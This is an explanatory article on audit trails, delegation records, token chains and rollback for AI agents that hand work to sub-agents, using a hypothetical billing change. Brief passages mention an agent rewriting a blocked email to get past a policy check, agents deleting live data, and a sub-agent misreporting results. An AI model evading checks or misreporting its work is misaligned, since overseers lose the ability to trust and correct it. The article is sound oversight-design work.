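# Audit trails and rollback when AI agents delegate to sub-agents

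## What sub-agents and delegation boundaries are

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as editing files, querying databases, sending email and making payments. An agent with a large task often splits it and hands the parts to sub-agents, which may split their parts again. The people responsible for the result then need an audit trail, a record from which someone who was not present can establish which agent did what and under what authority. They also need rollback, which here means any reversal of an agent's work. Banks and database engineers have relied on both for decades. Delegation makes both harder because one agent may give an order, another carry it out and a third report on it, without any of them having seen the whole task.

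### From model to agent

A language model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software that runs the model, turns it into an agent. It sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as querying the customer database. The harness reads the request, checks it against the operator's permission rules, runs the query and adds the result to the text it sends the model at the next step. The loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The model can draw only on this accumulated text, which engineers call the context, and on what it learned in training. The harness usually also writes the log.

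*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes an agent as a model plus the components that give it basic functions such as memory, and says that it acts by sending commands to tools. The paper distinguishes an agent from an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own history, tools and memory, much as one computer program can run as several processes at once. Two instances can share a model but have different instructions and powers, so an investigator who knows only which model deleted a table doesn't know which instance did it or what that instance was instructed and able to do.

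### How one agent starts another

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents. A sub-agent is an agent called by another agent rather than by a person. The calling agent starts it with a tool call. One example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose documentation describes what the main agent and sub-agent each see. The main agent writes a prompt and passes it to a tool named Agent. The harness then opens a new conversation, possibly with a smaller and cheaper model, and runs the same agent loop there.

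According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build on the same software, that prompt is the only content the parent passes down. The sub-agent also starts with its own standing instructions, its tool definitions and, in most cases, the project's shared instruction file. It does not receive the parent's conversation, the results of the parent's earlier tool calls or the parent's own standing instructions. Suppose a manager told the parent in her first message to leave customers in one region alone. The sub-agent knows this only if the parent repeated it in the prompt. (There is one exception, the fork, a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.)

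A sub-agent also passes little back to its parent. Only its final message returns, while its tool calls and intermediate results stay in its own context. This is deliberate, because it lets a sub-agent read dozens of files while adding only a paragraph to the parent's context. But the parent may summarise that paragraph again in its own answer, so the user can end up reading a summary of a summary. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation and 20 running at once. The model decides when to start them and how many, so "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents", as Anthropic's guide puts it. Sub-agents of the main conversation normally run in the background, so several can be making changes at the same time while the orchestrator continues its own work.

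Permissions pass from parent to sub-agent more freely than information does. Unless the operator sets limits, a sub-agent inherits most of the parent's tools and its permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need a person's approval. The sub-agent's report carries no comparable authority back to the parent. Anthropic's harness adds a header to a returned report that marks any instruction or claim of approval in it as the sub-agent's words, without the user's authority. The harness also scans the report for text that imitates its own messages, which protects the parent against smuggled instructions but does not test whether the report is true. In one permission mode, a classifier reviews the sub-agent's work and report before delivery, but this is still one model's judgment of another's work.

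### Delegation and function calls

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does which task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles, clear intent and some basis for trust between the parties. This definition distinguishes delegating to a sub-agent from a program calling a function, even if the sub-agent starts through a tool call. The paper normally reserves the word "delegation" for tasks more complex than a system subroutine would handle.

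This definition describes delegation done well, and the same researchers complain that present systems fall short of it. An auditor still needs its central idea, that delegation transfers a task together with the authority to carry it out and the responsibility for the outcome. A function that refunds $20 to a named customer does one thing, which a programmer fixed in advance, so a log of its inputs and result is nearly a full account. An agent told to refund everyone affected by a price change has to work out who was affected, in what order to pay them, and whether to try again after an error. It needs authority to make payments, which is much broader than permission to make a single one. The instruction and the final report don't record the choices the agent made in between.

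A sub-agent with one read-only tool and a tightly worded prompt is close to a function, so the line between the two is not sharp. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing atomic execution, where the agent follows a strict specification, from open-ended delegation, where it may break up the goal and pursue sub-goals of its own. They also accept that below a certain level of risk and complexity, the overhead of formal delegation outweighs the value of the task. So it seems reasonable to let the amount of recording depend on how much discretion and power the orchestrator gives the sub-agent.

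The analogy with human organisations is weakest on responsibility. In a chain where A delegates to B and B to C, Tomašev and colleagues want B to answer to A for C's work, as a contractor answers for a subcontractor. But AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues point out, and no court can make B pay. In practice, such a rule means that B has to check C's work before passing it on, while some person or company remains liable. Tracing damage back to that person or company requires a record of the chain.

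The point at which a task, data or authority passes from one agent to another, or a result passes back, is a delegation boundary.

### A billing change with four agents

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to move 400 customers to a new price plan. Its billing manager gives the job to an orchestrator, O, which has access to the customer database, the email service and the payment provider. O delegates the database change to a sub-agent, M. The customer table has no column for the new plan, so M delegates editing the schema (the definition of the table's columns) to another sub-agent, S. O also delegates to a third sub-agent, N, which must send each customer an email and a $20 refund, $8,000 in total.

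| Boundary | Task and data going down | Credential going down | Result coming back |
|---|---|---|---|
| O to M | Move 400 customers to the new plan; a list of account numbers | Read and write access to the customer table, with permission to change its columns | A short report with the number of customers moved and any errors |
| M to S | Add a column for the new plan; the table's definition, without customer data | Permission to change the columns of that one table | A message that the column exists |
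| O to N | Email and refund 400 customers; names, email addresses and payment references | A key for the email service, and a payment token that allows refunds of up to $20 | The number of emails and refunds sent |

The credentials in the table get narrower further down the delegation chain. Tomašev and colleagues call this privilege attenuation and say that an agent that sub-delegates should pass on only the access the sub-task needs, so that a compromise at the edge of the network does not spread. The example assumes a careful operator. With default settings like Claude Code's, S would inherit most of M's tools and could do considerably more than add a column.

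Each agent also lacks information that matters. Nothing in S's context shows that 400 bills depend on its column. N may finish before M does, and N's context doesn't show whether the plan change worked. S's work never appears in O's context, and O may have no sign that S exists unless M mentions it in its report.

N's emails and refunds are external effects, changes outside the agent system's own state. Tomašev and colleagues treat sending an external email as irreversible, like executing a financial trade or deleting a database, and would place stricter limits on such tasks. Drafting the email is reversible. A $20 refund is also irreversible, because the company can charge the customer again but cannot erase the original refund.

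### Audit trails, debugging logs and live monitoring

The four agents will produce plenty of data even if nobody plans an audit trail, but most of it will be for debugging. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse, which give developers traces of model calls, tool calls and agent steps, typically within one application. Developers use these traces to find out why an agent went wrong and can delete them once they have fixed the bug.

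Tomašev and colleagues define live monitoring as systematically observing, measuring and verifying the state, progress and outcomes of a delegated task. One of its purposes is to let someone step in while the task is still running. A monitor on the billing change might raise an alarm if N started to issue refunds twice as fast as expected. It can do this without keeping a record that someone unfamiliar with the task could use six months later.

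An audit trail is for the stranger. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines auditability as the property that a system "produces, preserves, and exposes enough trustworthy evidence" for accountability, and explicitly separates it from observability and monitoring. It names five conditions that an audit after deployment has to meet together:

- action recoverability
- lifecycle coverage
- policy checkability
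- responsibility attribution
- evidence integrity

A good debugging trace might do well on the first of these but not necessarily on the last two, because a developer fixing her own software seldom needs to prove to an outsider who authorised a step or that nobody has edited the file since.

Conventional corporate audit logs have the opposite gap. Companies collect events from many tools in central security systems, and these records outlive the debugging session. But *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* finds that they centre on single events and have no native way to represent authority that one party has delegated and another has passed on. The payment provider's log would show 400 refunds under the company's token, but not that N made them, that O had told N to, or that the manager had approved $20 per person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives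 a smaller example of the same accountability gap, in which agent A asks agent B to delete a file and B deletes it. A record of the deletion alone points to B and omits A's request, which happened at the boundary between them. Both cases lack a delegation record, which is the audit entry for one handover and shows who delegated what to whom, with what authority and within what limits.

The same file can serve more than one of these purposes, often depending on who keeps it and for how long. Claude Code stores a separate transcript for each sub-agent, and the transcript survives when the harness condenses the main conversation to save space. These transcripts are rich material for debugging, but Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default, and a customer may well dispute a bill later than that. An operator who wants to use the transcripts as evidence has to extend the retention period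 or copy them elsewhere, and would still have to show that nobody had altered them.

### Reconstruction and reversal

The billing change raises two questions. What record would let an outsider, such as an accountant unfamiliar with the manager or the software, reconstruct what the four agents did? And how can the company reverse the work if M's account of a failure is wrong?

Suppose S adds the column and M moves 150 customers, but M then stops and wrongly reports to O that the schema edit failed and no customer has moved. This could happen without any deception, for example if M misread an error message. O has only the report, which gives it no reason to reverse anything in the database. O might reasonably start M again on all 400 customers, 150 of whom are already on the new plan. Meanwhile, N has refunded everybody. The damage can be worse than a muddled price plan, since agents have also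 deleted live company data.

Rollback depends on the audit trail because it can only reverse what somebody recorded. A reversal based on M's report would leave the 150 customers where they are. One based on the database's own list of changes would find them, provided that someone kept the list and could tell M's changes from those of the other people and programs using the same table that afternoon. Restoring the whole database from a saved copy would also remove changes that nobody listed, but it requires the copy as a record and does not reverse the refunds. To take those back, the company needs to know which payments N made, and the line "400 refunds sent" in N's report does not identify any of them.

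Chan and colleagues place both attribution and rollback in what they call agent infrastructure, technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents themselves. They compare it to traffic lights and roundabouts, which affect everyone who uses the road, whereas driver training affects the driver. Better training might make M's reports more accurate, but a record that M does not write is still useful when that training fails. They also note that a rollback mechanism makes reversal possible but does not determine when to use it. The condition that starts a rollback is its trigger. In the billing change, a trigger that depended on M reporting the 150 customers correctly would never fire.

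## What is recorded when one agent hands work to another

O hands the database work to M in a single tool call, but the delegation lasts until M has reported back and its access to the customer table has ended. To reconstruct the delegation, an outsider needs an entry for every event during that time, including those that change nothing in the database, such as a refusal, a rejected report or an expired permission.

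### One delegation from start to finish

First, the trail needs the exact prompt that O wrote and the list of 400 account numbers sent with it, because M knows little else about the job. It also needs the manager's original instruction to O. If O left part of that instruction out of the prompt, such as the exclusion of a region, an auditor has to compare the two texts to see where it was lost.

The grant of authority needs its own entry because M's credential allows more than its instructions call for. O asks M to change 400 rows, but the credential lets M change any row in the table. If M changes a row outside those 400, it has violated its instructions without exceeding its permissions. The entry should identify the credential, what it allows, who issued it and when it expires.

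M then accepts or refuses the task. In Claude Code, the sub-agent starts when its parent calls the tool, so the start of M's instance has to count as acceptance. A refusal is easier to leave out of the trail. M might reply that the table has no column for the new plan and stop, and O might then reword the task and start another sub-agent. Without an entry for the refusal, the trail shows one delegation instead of two and doesn't show that M had already told O about the missing column.

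The record of each tool call needs the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the time. If the call changes stored data, the record also needs the previous value. An engineer who has to put one customer back on her old plan can't do it from an entry that shows only that M updated the customer table.

Agents often retry after a failure or switch to a different tool or model. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor can't tell from a log of only the final email whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the check. In the billing change, M's first run moved 150 customers before it stopped. If the log merges that run with a second run over all 400, they look like one ordinary job. The log therefore needs to number each attempt, record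 why it ended and link it to the previous attempt.

A human approval needs the person's identity, the time and the exact action she approved. "Refunds approved" is too vague if the manager had agreed to $20 for each of 400 named customers. When M delegates the schema edit to S, that handover needs a complete delegation record too, with a pointer to the record for O and M. (Proving that a given action really belongs to a given delegation is harder than storing a pointer, and the next section deals with it.)

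The trail should record M's report word for word, even if it is wrong, and a later correction should not overwrite it. M's false statement that no customer had moved explains why O started the job again. The trail should also record whether O accepted the report, rejected it or checked it against the database first. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether O checked the report and was still misled, or never checked it.

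The last thing to record is the end of the delegation. A cancellation needs two times, one for when somebody ordered it and one for when M's calls stopped, because the company may have to reverse whatever M did in between. Expiry happens without any agent acting, so the service that checks the credential has to log it.

### Four types of record

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has received several proposals for recording these events. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, May 2026) sorts them into four types of record. In one of its examples, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Without linked records, she can't find out which of the three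 agents was at fault.

| Record type | What it captures | Entries from O's delegation to M |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, instructions, approvals and refusals, including dialogue between agents | The manager's instruction, O's prompt, any refusal by M, M's report |
| Action | An event at the tool or service where it took effect | Each change to the customer table, in each attempt |
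| Delegation | Who assigned authority to whom, its scope and the constraints on its use | O to M, and then M to S |
| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, such as a grant, an extra approval, a narrowing, a revocation or an expiry | The issue of M's credential, the narrower one for S, and the end of both |

Every record carries a reference to an earlier event and a trace identifier shared by all records of the same job. With these, an auditor can work out which events caused which, even if the records come from different companies. The auditor can also replay the authorization transitions in sequence to see what M was allowed to do at any given minute. A list of M's current permissions can't show this once somebody has changed them.

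O's acceptance of M's report doesn't fit neatly into any of the four types. It might be an interaction record if O replies to M, but O may continue its own work without replying. The sample records also contain little detail. The delegation record lists the two agents, a permission to send email and an expiry time. The action record shows that an agent created a calendar event, but not the event's title, date or guests. None of the samples has a field for a checkpoint (a saved state that an execution can return to) or for a way to reverse the action. The field names are explicitly placeholders, so a later specification could fill these gaps.

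Kühlewind and Birkholz revised *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026) in September, keeping the four types and the samples. They added an option for each agent to keep its own store of records and send copies to the agent it is dealing with. They acknowledge that this places more trust in the agent's operator than an independent store would. The draft has no official standing and lapses in March 2027 unless they renew it. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) had also asked the IETF for a session on the subject, which the IETF declined in July.

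### Minimum fields and the missing recipient

Another IETF proposal has got further. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, deal mainly with how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which works on identity for software services, adopted their draft and replaced it in September with a successor, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). The July text, which the IETF (2026) published, requires audit events to include at least:

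- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system on whose behalf it acts, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the decision to allow or refuse it
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any revocation or remedial step, with its cause

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds seven minimum fields in the September version as well, and criticises them for covering the action requested but leaving out the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Zhao notes that OWASP, a software-security organisation, does ask for these arguments in its guidance on agents.

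In the billing change, N could log 400 entries that each contain its identifier, the manager's name, the payment provider, the word "refund", a decision to allow it and a time. A $5 refund, or a $20 refund to the wrong customer, would produce the same entry as a correct refund. The delegation chain is also hard to record, because the field for the user or system behind the agent has no obvious place for both O and the manager.

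The draft's seven fields are a minimum. The draft also requires operators to keep enough information to reconstruct an agent's behaviour. Taking that seriously means logging the recipient, but an operator who treats the seven fields as a checklist may leave it out. A companion draft submitted to the IETF would link the authorised request to a digest, or short fingerprint, of the request that the software recorded as sent. That could reveal that the recipient changed between approval and sending, although the digest alone doesn't show the recipient's name.

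The IETF text is stricter about approvals. A confirmation in the agent's own interface does not count as authorization until the software ties it to a grant from the authorization server, the separate service that issues permissions. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's log contains a user's confirmation of an email, but the server has no matching grant. The log shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under the user's account. Even a proper grant would not show what the user understood when approving it.

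A system can bind approvals to arguments without asking the manager 400 times. Zhao warns that approving every action separately may invite automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever the machine proposes, and argues that a grant for a defined batch can still be checked. The manager would probably give more attention to one approval that lists the 400 payment references and the $20 amount than to 400 pop-up windows.

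### The record for O and M

A delegation record that supports both auditing and rollback must contain more than either IETF list does. The example record below uses invented values.

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | D-17 | Lets later entries refer to this handover |
| Trace number | T-204 | Groups all records of the billing change |
| Parent record | I-3, the manager's instruction to O | Leads back to the person who asked |
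| Time | 12 May 2026, 14:00 UTC | Fixes the order of events |
| Delegator | O, with its instance number, model version and harness version | Separates this O from other copies |
| Sub-agent | M, with the same details | Separates this M from a later restart |
| On behalf of | The billing manager | Identifies the person whose authority O passes on |
| Task | The full prompt, in a separate store, with a digest here | Shows what M knew |
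| Input data | The 400 account numbers, stored in the same way | Defines which customers M should move |
| Authority | Read and write access to the customer table, including its columns, with a digest of the token | Shows what M could do |
| Approval | A-5, the manager's approval of the plan change for these accounts | Shows that a person agreed to these arguments |
| Declared limits | 400 accounts, the price plan only, two retries, expiry at 16:00 | Gives auditors and software something to test |
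| Further delegation | One sub-agent, for the new column only | Makes S expected and a second helper suspicious |
| Expected result | A list of the accounts moved, with any errors | Gives O something it can compare with the database |
| Checkpoint | C-9, a copy of the customer table and of M's starting context from 13:58 | Gives a restore a place to return to |
| Registered reversals | For a plan change, write back the saved old plan; for the new column, delete it after reversing the plan changes | Tells the company how to reverse each action |

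D-17 contains a digest of the token instead of the token itself, because anyone who finds a working credential in a log can use it. The IETF text recommends the same precaution. Acceptance, retries, M's report, O's response and expiry happen after D-17 is written, so they become separate entries that refer to it, and nobody has to edit the original.

The expected result is a list of accounts because the count in M's short report would not identify them. M can still get the list wrong, so the list should not replace the database's own record of changes.

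The last two rows are for rollback, and neither IETF proposal includes them among its sample or minimum fields. The closest AIMS field covers remedial steps taken afterward. The company should fill in both rows before M starts, because M may later misdiagnose its own failure. The reversals should come from the people who maintain the database tool and know what deleting a column does. For N, the row would list a new charge to reverse each refund and no reversal for the email.

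M's access is broad enough for it to take actions that have no registered reversal, such as deleting a customer. The company's trusted runtime, software outside the agents' reach that every tool call must pass through, could block such actions or refer them to a person. That would slow some legitimate work, but otherwise the company would discover the missing reversals during an incident.

### Five dimensions and one missing field

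It is still unclear how much of a trail is enough, even with all these fields available. *Auditable Agents* starts from the verdict an audit has to deliver, which has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part depends on one of five conditions that the paper calls dimensions.

Action recoverability has two measures. The first is the share of relevant actions that have any entry, and the second is the average share of the necessary fields that those entries contain. Suppose an investigator needs the payment reference, amount, time and result of each refund, but the log has an entry for every refund with only the time and result. The first measure is 100% and the second is 50%, and the investigator can't tell from the log who received the money.

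Lifecycle coverage concerns phases such as approvals, retries and handovers. The paper measures both the share of phases that appear in the record and the size of the missing ones, since a record that covers nine of ten phases could lack one step or a thousand. A missing approval could mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody logged the approval. The paper suggests that systems may need explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, and it leaves the measurement problem open. For O and M, a line stating "no further approval required" would remove one such doubt with almost no effort.

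Policy checkability means that software can decide from the record whether an action followed a rule. This works for structural rules, such as a ban on using a certain tool without prior approval, but not yet for rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. Responsibility attribution requires the whole chain behind an action. For the new column, that chain runs from S through M and O to the manager, so a record that stops at M is incomplete. Evidence integrity is how well the record is protected against later changes, which the paper grades from no protection to digitally signed entries. A later section covers that protection and who writes the log.

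Under Proposition 1 in *Auditable Agents*, a rule is decidable only if an auditor can recover every field the rule needs from the entries bearing on it. If even one needed field is missing from all those entries, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate", however many other events the system has logged.

If the input data were missing from D-17 and from everywhere else in the trail, the database's list of changes would still show that M moved 150 accounts, with the time and the old and new plan for each. But nobody could tell whether M moved only accounts on O's list, even with ten thousand more entries about M's queries. Nor could anyone check the rule that M should move every listed account, or the rule that a retry should cover only listed accounts that haven't moved yet. An auditor could still check that M stopped by 16:00 and that S changed only columns. Rollback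 would also be harder, because the company could find the 150 changes but couldn't tell which of them it wanted.

A field counts as missing only if it is missing everywhere. If the stored prompt contains the account numbers, the rules remain decidable, which is a good reason to keep the prompt. The proposition also takes the list of necessary fields as given, but in practice part of the evidence is sometimes enough to prove a violation. For example, if M had changed 401 accounts and the record had kept the limit of 400, at least one of those accounts must have been outside the list, whichever accounts were on it. The paper acknowledges that the proposition is not a deep result. It is useful as a design rule, which is to choose the rules first and then check that the record has a place for every field they need.

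When the surviving records can't settle a question, the auditor should also report it as undecidable. Zhao, who also co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, gives the example of an email for which the server's log of grants has been lost. No grant appears in any surviving record, but reporting that none existed would be a mistake. The auditor should name the missing record, treat its loss as a separate failing, and not hold the gap for or against the agent.

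The five dimensions make a useful checklist, but there is limited evidence that they work as a complete audit method. *Auditable Agents* tests separate mechanisms, all built by its authors, and does not audit a deployed system from start to finish. It also gives no guidance on what score is good enough for each dimension.

### What Article 12 requires

European law requires much less detail than D-17. Article 12 of the EU AI Act says that high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. According to Zhao, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. It probably doesn't apply to an agent that only moves customers to a new price plan, but it probably would apply to one that decided which customers were creditworthy.

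Zhao criticizes Article 12 for not specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could log every model call automatically and still be unable to show that a person had approved the refunds. The requirement quoted above also doesn't specifically address delegation, so it leaves open whether M's handover to S needs its own entry.

Technical standards may supply some of the detail. Zhao lists an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, which was awaiting approval. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format that cites the Act and requires fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. That draft is one person's submission to the IETF, and following it would not by itself establish compliance with the law.

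### Volume, personal data and deletion

Recording each call takes little time. *Auditable Agents* reports on Aegis, a program that intercepts tool calls, checks them against rules and writes signed records. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took at most 23.1 milliseconds longer. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would hardly notice the delay. These figures measure delay in the paper's own tool and give little information about storage.

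The action records are small. N makes 800 external calls (one email and one refund for each customer), which would take up 1.6 megabytes at two kilobytes per entry. Full prompts, tool outputs and copies of the customer table take up far more. If M changes only 400 rows, saving those customers' old plans would take less space than copying the whole table, but it would not help if M damaged something else.

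Recording personal data is the more serious drawback. The fields that make the trail useful, such as recipients, payment references and old price plans, are mostly information about customers. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that full audit records can conflict with the data minimisation principle in laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but offers no worked-out solution. Kühlewind and Birkholz would keep the content of conversations in a separate store and put only a digest in the shared log. They would also have action records refer to tool outputs by digest. Where a record must include the full content, they would encrypt it for a particular auditor.

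Digests don't always hide the data they are computed from. Anyone with the company's customer list can compute the digest of every email address and look for a match, unless the digest also depends on a secret key. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that links between records also reveal information. A trace number that passes between companies shows that a job exists and roughly how large it is, and the delegation chain shows who took part. They suggest replacing the chain with a meaningless identifier when it leaves the company, and keeping the information needed to recover the chain inside. An outside auditor then needs the company's cooperation to follow the chain.

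Zhao recommends that an independent record of an agent's actions contain only the fields that the chosen rules need, with limits on who can access them and how long the company keeps them. This is sensible, but Proposition 1 shows that if a regulator or customer later asks about a rule that nobody had in mind, the record may lack the field needed to decide whether the agent followed it. *Auditable Agents* states that no later analysis can recover a field that left no trace. A company therefore has to keep some data it may never use or accept that it can't answer some questions.

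The conflict is sharpest over deletion. European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, but the company may need the same data to answer a dispute. Different retention periods for different fields would reduce the problem. The company needs the old price plans for rollback only until it decides to keep the change, but it could keep D-17 itself, without the customer list, for years. If a customer exercises her right to erasure, the company can delete her details from the separate store and leave the digest in the log, though it can then no longer use that store to show what N sent her. Her details also remain in checkpoint C-9, so the company has to delete them there too or keep a list of erasures to repeat after any restore.

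## Linking each action to the delegation that allowed it

A delegation record such as D-17 is of little use if nobody can tell which database changes M made under it. Companies often create this problem by giving several agents one service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, when three agents share such an account, all their actions look the same in the logs.

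### Two explanations for one log

Suppose the operator of the billing change takes this shortcut and gives M and N a single login, billing-agent. Either agent may put a customer's account on hold when something goes wrong, M if a plan change fails and N if a refund fails. The database log then contains these two entries:

| Time | Login | Change | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20:03 | billing-agent | Customer 118 put on hold | T-204 |
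| 14:20:04 | billing-agent | Customer 305 put on hold | T-204 |

Every entry in the log fits two explanations: either M put customer 118 on hold and N put customer 305 on hold, or the reverse. In the first case, 118 still needs the new plan and 305 is still owed $20. In the second, 118 is owed the money and 305 still needs the new plan. If the company wants to reverse M's work and keep N's, it doesn't know which hold to lift.

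*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* proves the general case, which it calls non-identifiability. An assignment pairs each logged event with the delegation under which it ran. Ordinary logging records the events, their attributes (such as the actor, action and time) and the causal links between them, but not the assignment. If nothing in the log depends on the assignment, different assignments produce the same log, so nobody can recover the correct one from the log. With two delegations, *n* events have 2ⁿ possible assignments, which is four for the two holds and over a million for 20 events.

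The proof assumes that no attribute reveals the delegation, and its conclusion follows almost immediately. It doesn't show that real logs always lack such an attribute. An investigator might also find a declined refund for customer 305 in the payment provider's log, one second before the hold. That would be reasonable evidence for N, but M could have failed on the same customer at the same moment. A separate login for each agent would remove the doubt, because the log would then contain something that depends on the delegation.

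### Why times and traces don't settle it

M and N work in parallel, so both holds were placed while both delegations were active. Timestamps would identify the agent only if one delegation had ended before the other began.

Trace identifiers look more promising. T-204 appears on both entries because it covers the whole job, but tracing software usually also numbers each step and records the step that caused it. If every system passes these numbers on, an investigator may well be able to follow each hold back to M or N.

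Parent-child links in a trace show what caused an action, which can differ from what authorised it. Suppose N reports a failed refund, O forwards the report to M, and M puts the customer on hold. The trace links the hold to N's failed refund, although M placed the hold under its own authority. One delegation can also produce several unconnected traces, since a retry may start a new one. Session numbers have similar weaknesses. M gets a new number when it restarts, S has its own, and neither number shows that S was working for M.

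The same paper measured the problem in computer-generated workflows with 10,000 invented users and 100,000 agents, where 60–80% of events carried trace identifiers. When tasks ran in parallel across several tools, grouping events by trace recovered only 6% of the events in the median delegation, and the median delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces. With many retries, grouping recovered 4%, and the median delegation was split into 55 pieces.

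The workflow with sub-agents gave the opposite result. Each delegation produced one connected trace, and grouping events by trace recovered every event in the median delegation. The paper calls this a coincidence of the test's design, which is plausible, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about how often traces fail when agents delegate. The experiment also doesn't test the paper's own remedy, which scores perfectly by construction on the events it covers.

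### Attaching the delegation when the action runs

The remedy is a gateway, which is software between the agents and their tools that attaches the delegation to each call as it happens. In the billing change, it would work like this:

1. O starts M. The gateway creates the identifier D-17, links it to the billing manager and to this instance of M, and gives M its own login. N gets a different login and a different identifier.
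2. M asks to put customer 118 on hold. The gateway recognises M's login and looks up D-17.
3. The gateway writes D-17 into the log entry and forwards the request to the database.
4. M starts S. The gateway creates D-18 and records D-17 as its parent, so a search for D-17 and its descendants finds the work of both agents.

If a call arrives without a known delegation, the gateway marks it as unbound instead of leaving the field empty. An auditor couldn't tell from an empty field whether nobody had delegated the action or the software had failed to record the delegation.

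The separate login matters as much as the identifier. If M could write any identifier, it could label its own calls with N's. The gateway therefore treats whatever an agent supplies as an unverified hint and relies on what it can establish itself. M's login shows which instance made a call, as long as no other program has obtained the login. If M is working on two delegations at once, the login doesn't show which one the call belongs to. The gateway can check that it issued both identifiers to M, but it has to rely on M to report which one applies. Starting a new instance for each delegation, as Claude Code does by default, avoids this problem.

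The database's own log may still list every change under the gateway's login. Matching the two logs requires the gateway to pass the database either D-17 or a request number that the database stores.

The paper's small trial, with about 70,000 events, suggests that the overhead is modest. The extra fields added 247 bytes per event, and 95% of calls took at most 0.29 milliseconds longer. However, the gateway covers only the calls that pass through it. It can serve as the trusted runtime if the agents can neither alter nor bypass it. The paper also allows a library inside the agent's own process, which is easier to install but gives weaker assurance that every call passes through it.

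### Tokens with nested actors

When an agent calls another company's service, the request has to carry information about the delegation. An access token, a credential that an authorization server issues for limited use, can hold this information. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) describes how a program can trade one token for another, and distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If M impersonates the billing manager, it receives all her rights in that context and the database can't distinguish M from her. Under delegation, M acts for the manager but keeps its own identity.

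To get its own token, M sends O's token and proof of M's identity to the authorization server and asks for access to the customer database. The server checks the request against its rules and issues a token that keeps the manager as its subject but lists M as the current actor. O's entry moves inside M's. S later repeats the exchange with M's token.

| Token holder | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors | Permissions |
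|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | Billing manager | O | None | Customer table, email, refunds |
| M | Billing manager | M | O | Customer table, including its columns |
| S | Billing manager | S | M, then O | Columns of the customer table |

A valid token for S proves that the server approved S to act for the manager with these permissions, but not that S is the one presenting it, because a thief might have copied it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token. It also covers how the caller proves that it holds a secret key tied to the token, so a copied token would be useless without the key. In a companion draft on receipts for actors, McGuinness describes the profile as intentionally narrow, focusing on the current subject, the visible actors and the current caller.

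The token is weaker evidence about the earlier actors. The IETF's *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), a draft proposal, notes that the 2020 standard treats them as information only and doesn't define how to validate the path between them. The database should therefore base its decision about S's request on the manager and S, regardless of which earlier actors the token lists. The standard also doesn't specify what happens when one agent exchanges tokens twice, so M could appear twice in the chain and an auditor might mistake the repetition for another handover.

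*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal further. It defines six ways to carry a chain, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether it is only declared or also verified. The document is still a draft and expires in December 2026 unless renewed.

Even a fully verified chain of actors may not identify the job they were doing. If O delegates to M twice, both tokens may list the manager, O and M in the same order. The company needs the delegation identifier, or a different identity for each instance of M, to tell the two runs apart. The token also doesn't show that the manager wanted a new column, so an auditor needs her instruction and the prompts that followed it to establish that.

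### Authority that can only narrow

*SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, limits a sub-agent to the authority that everyone above it in the chain also holds. If *A*(x) is the set of permissions that x has at the moment of the call, the rule for S is:

authority of S = *A*(manager) ∩ *A*(O) ∩ *A*(M) ∩ *A*(S)

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions in all four sets count. If the company withdraws O's access at 14:30, M and S lose the same access immediately, even if their tokens expire at 16:00. This works only if some service checks the whole chain at every call. A database that checks only the token's signature and expiry time would keep accepting requests until 16:00.

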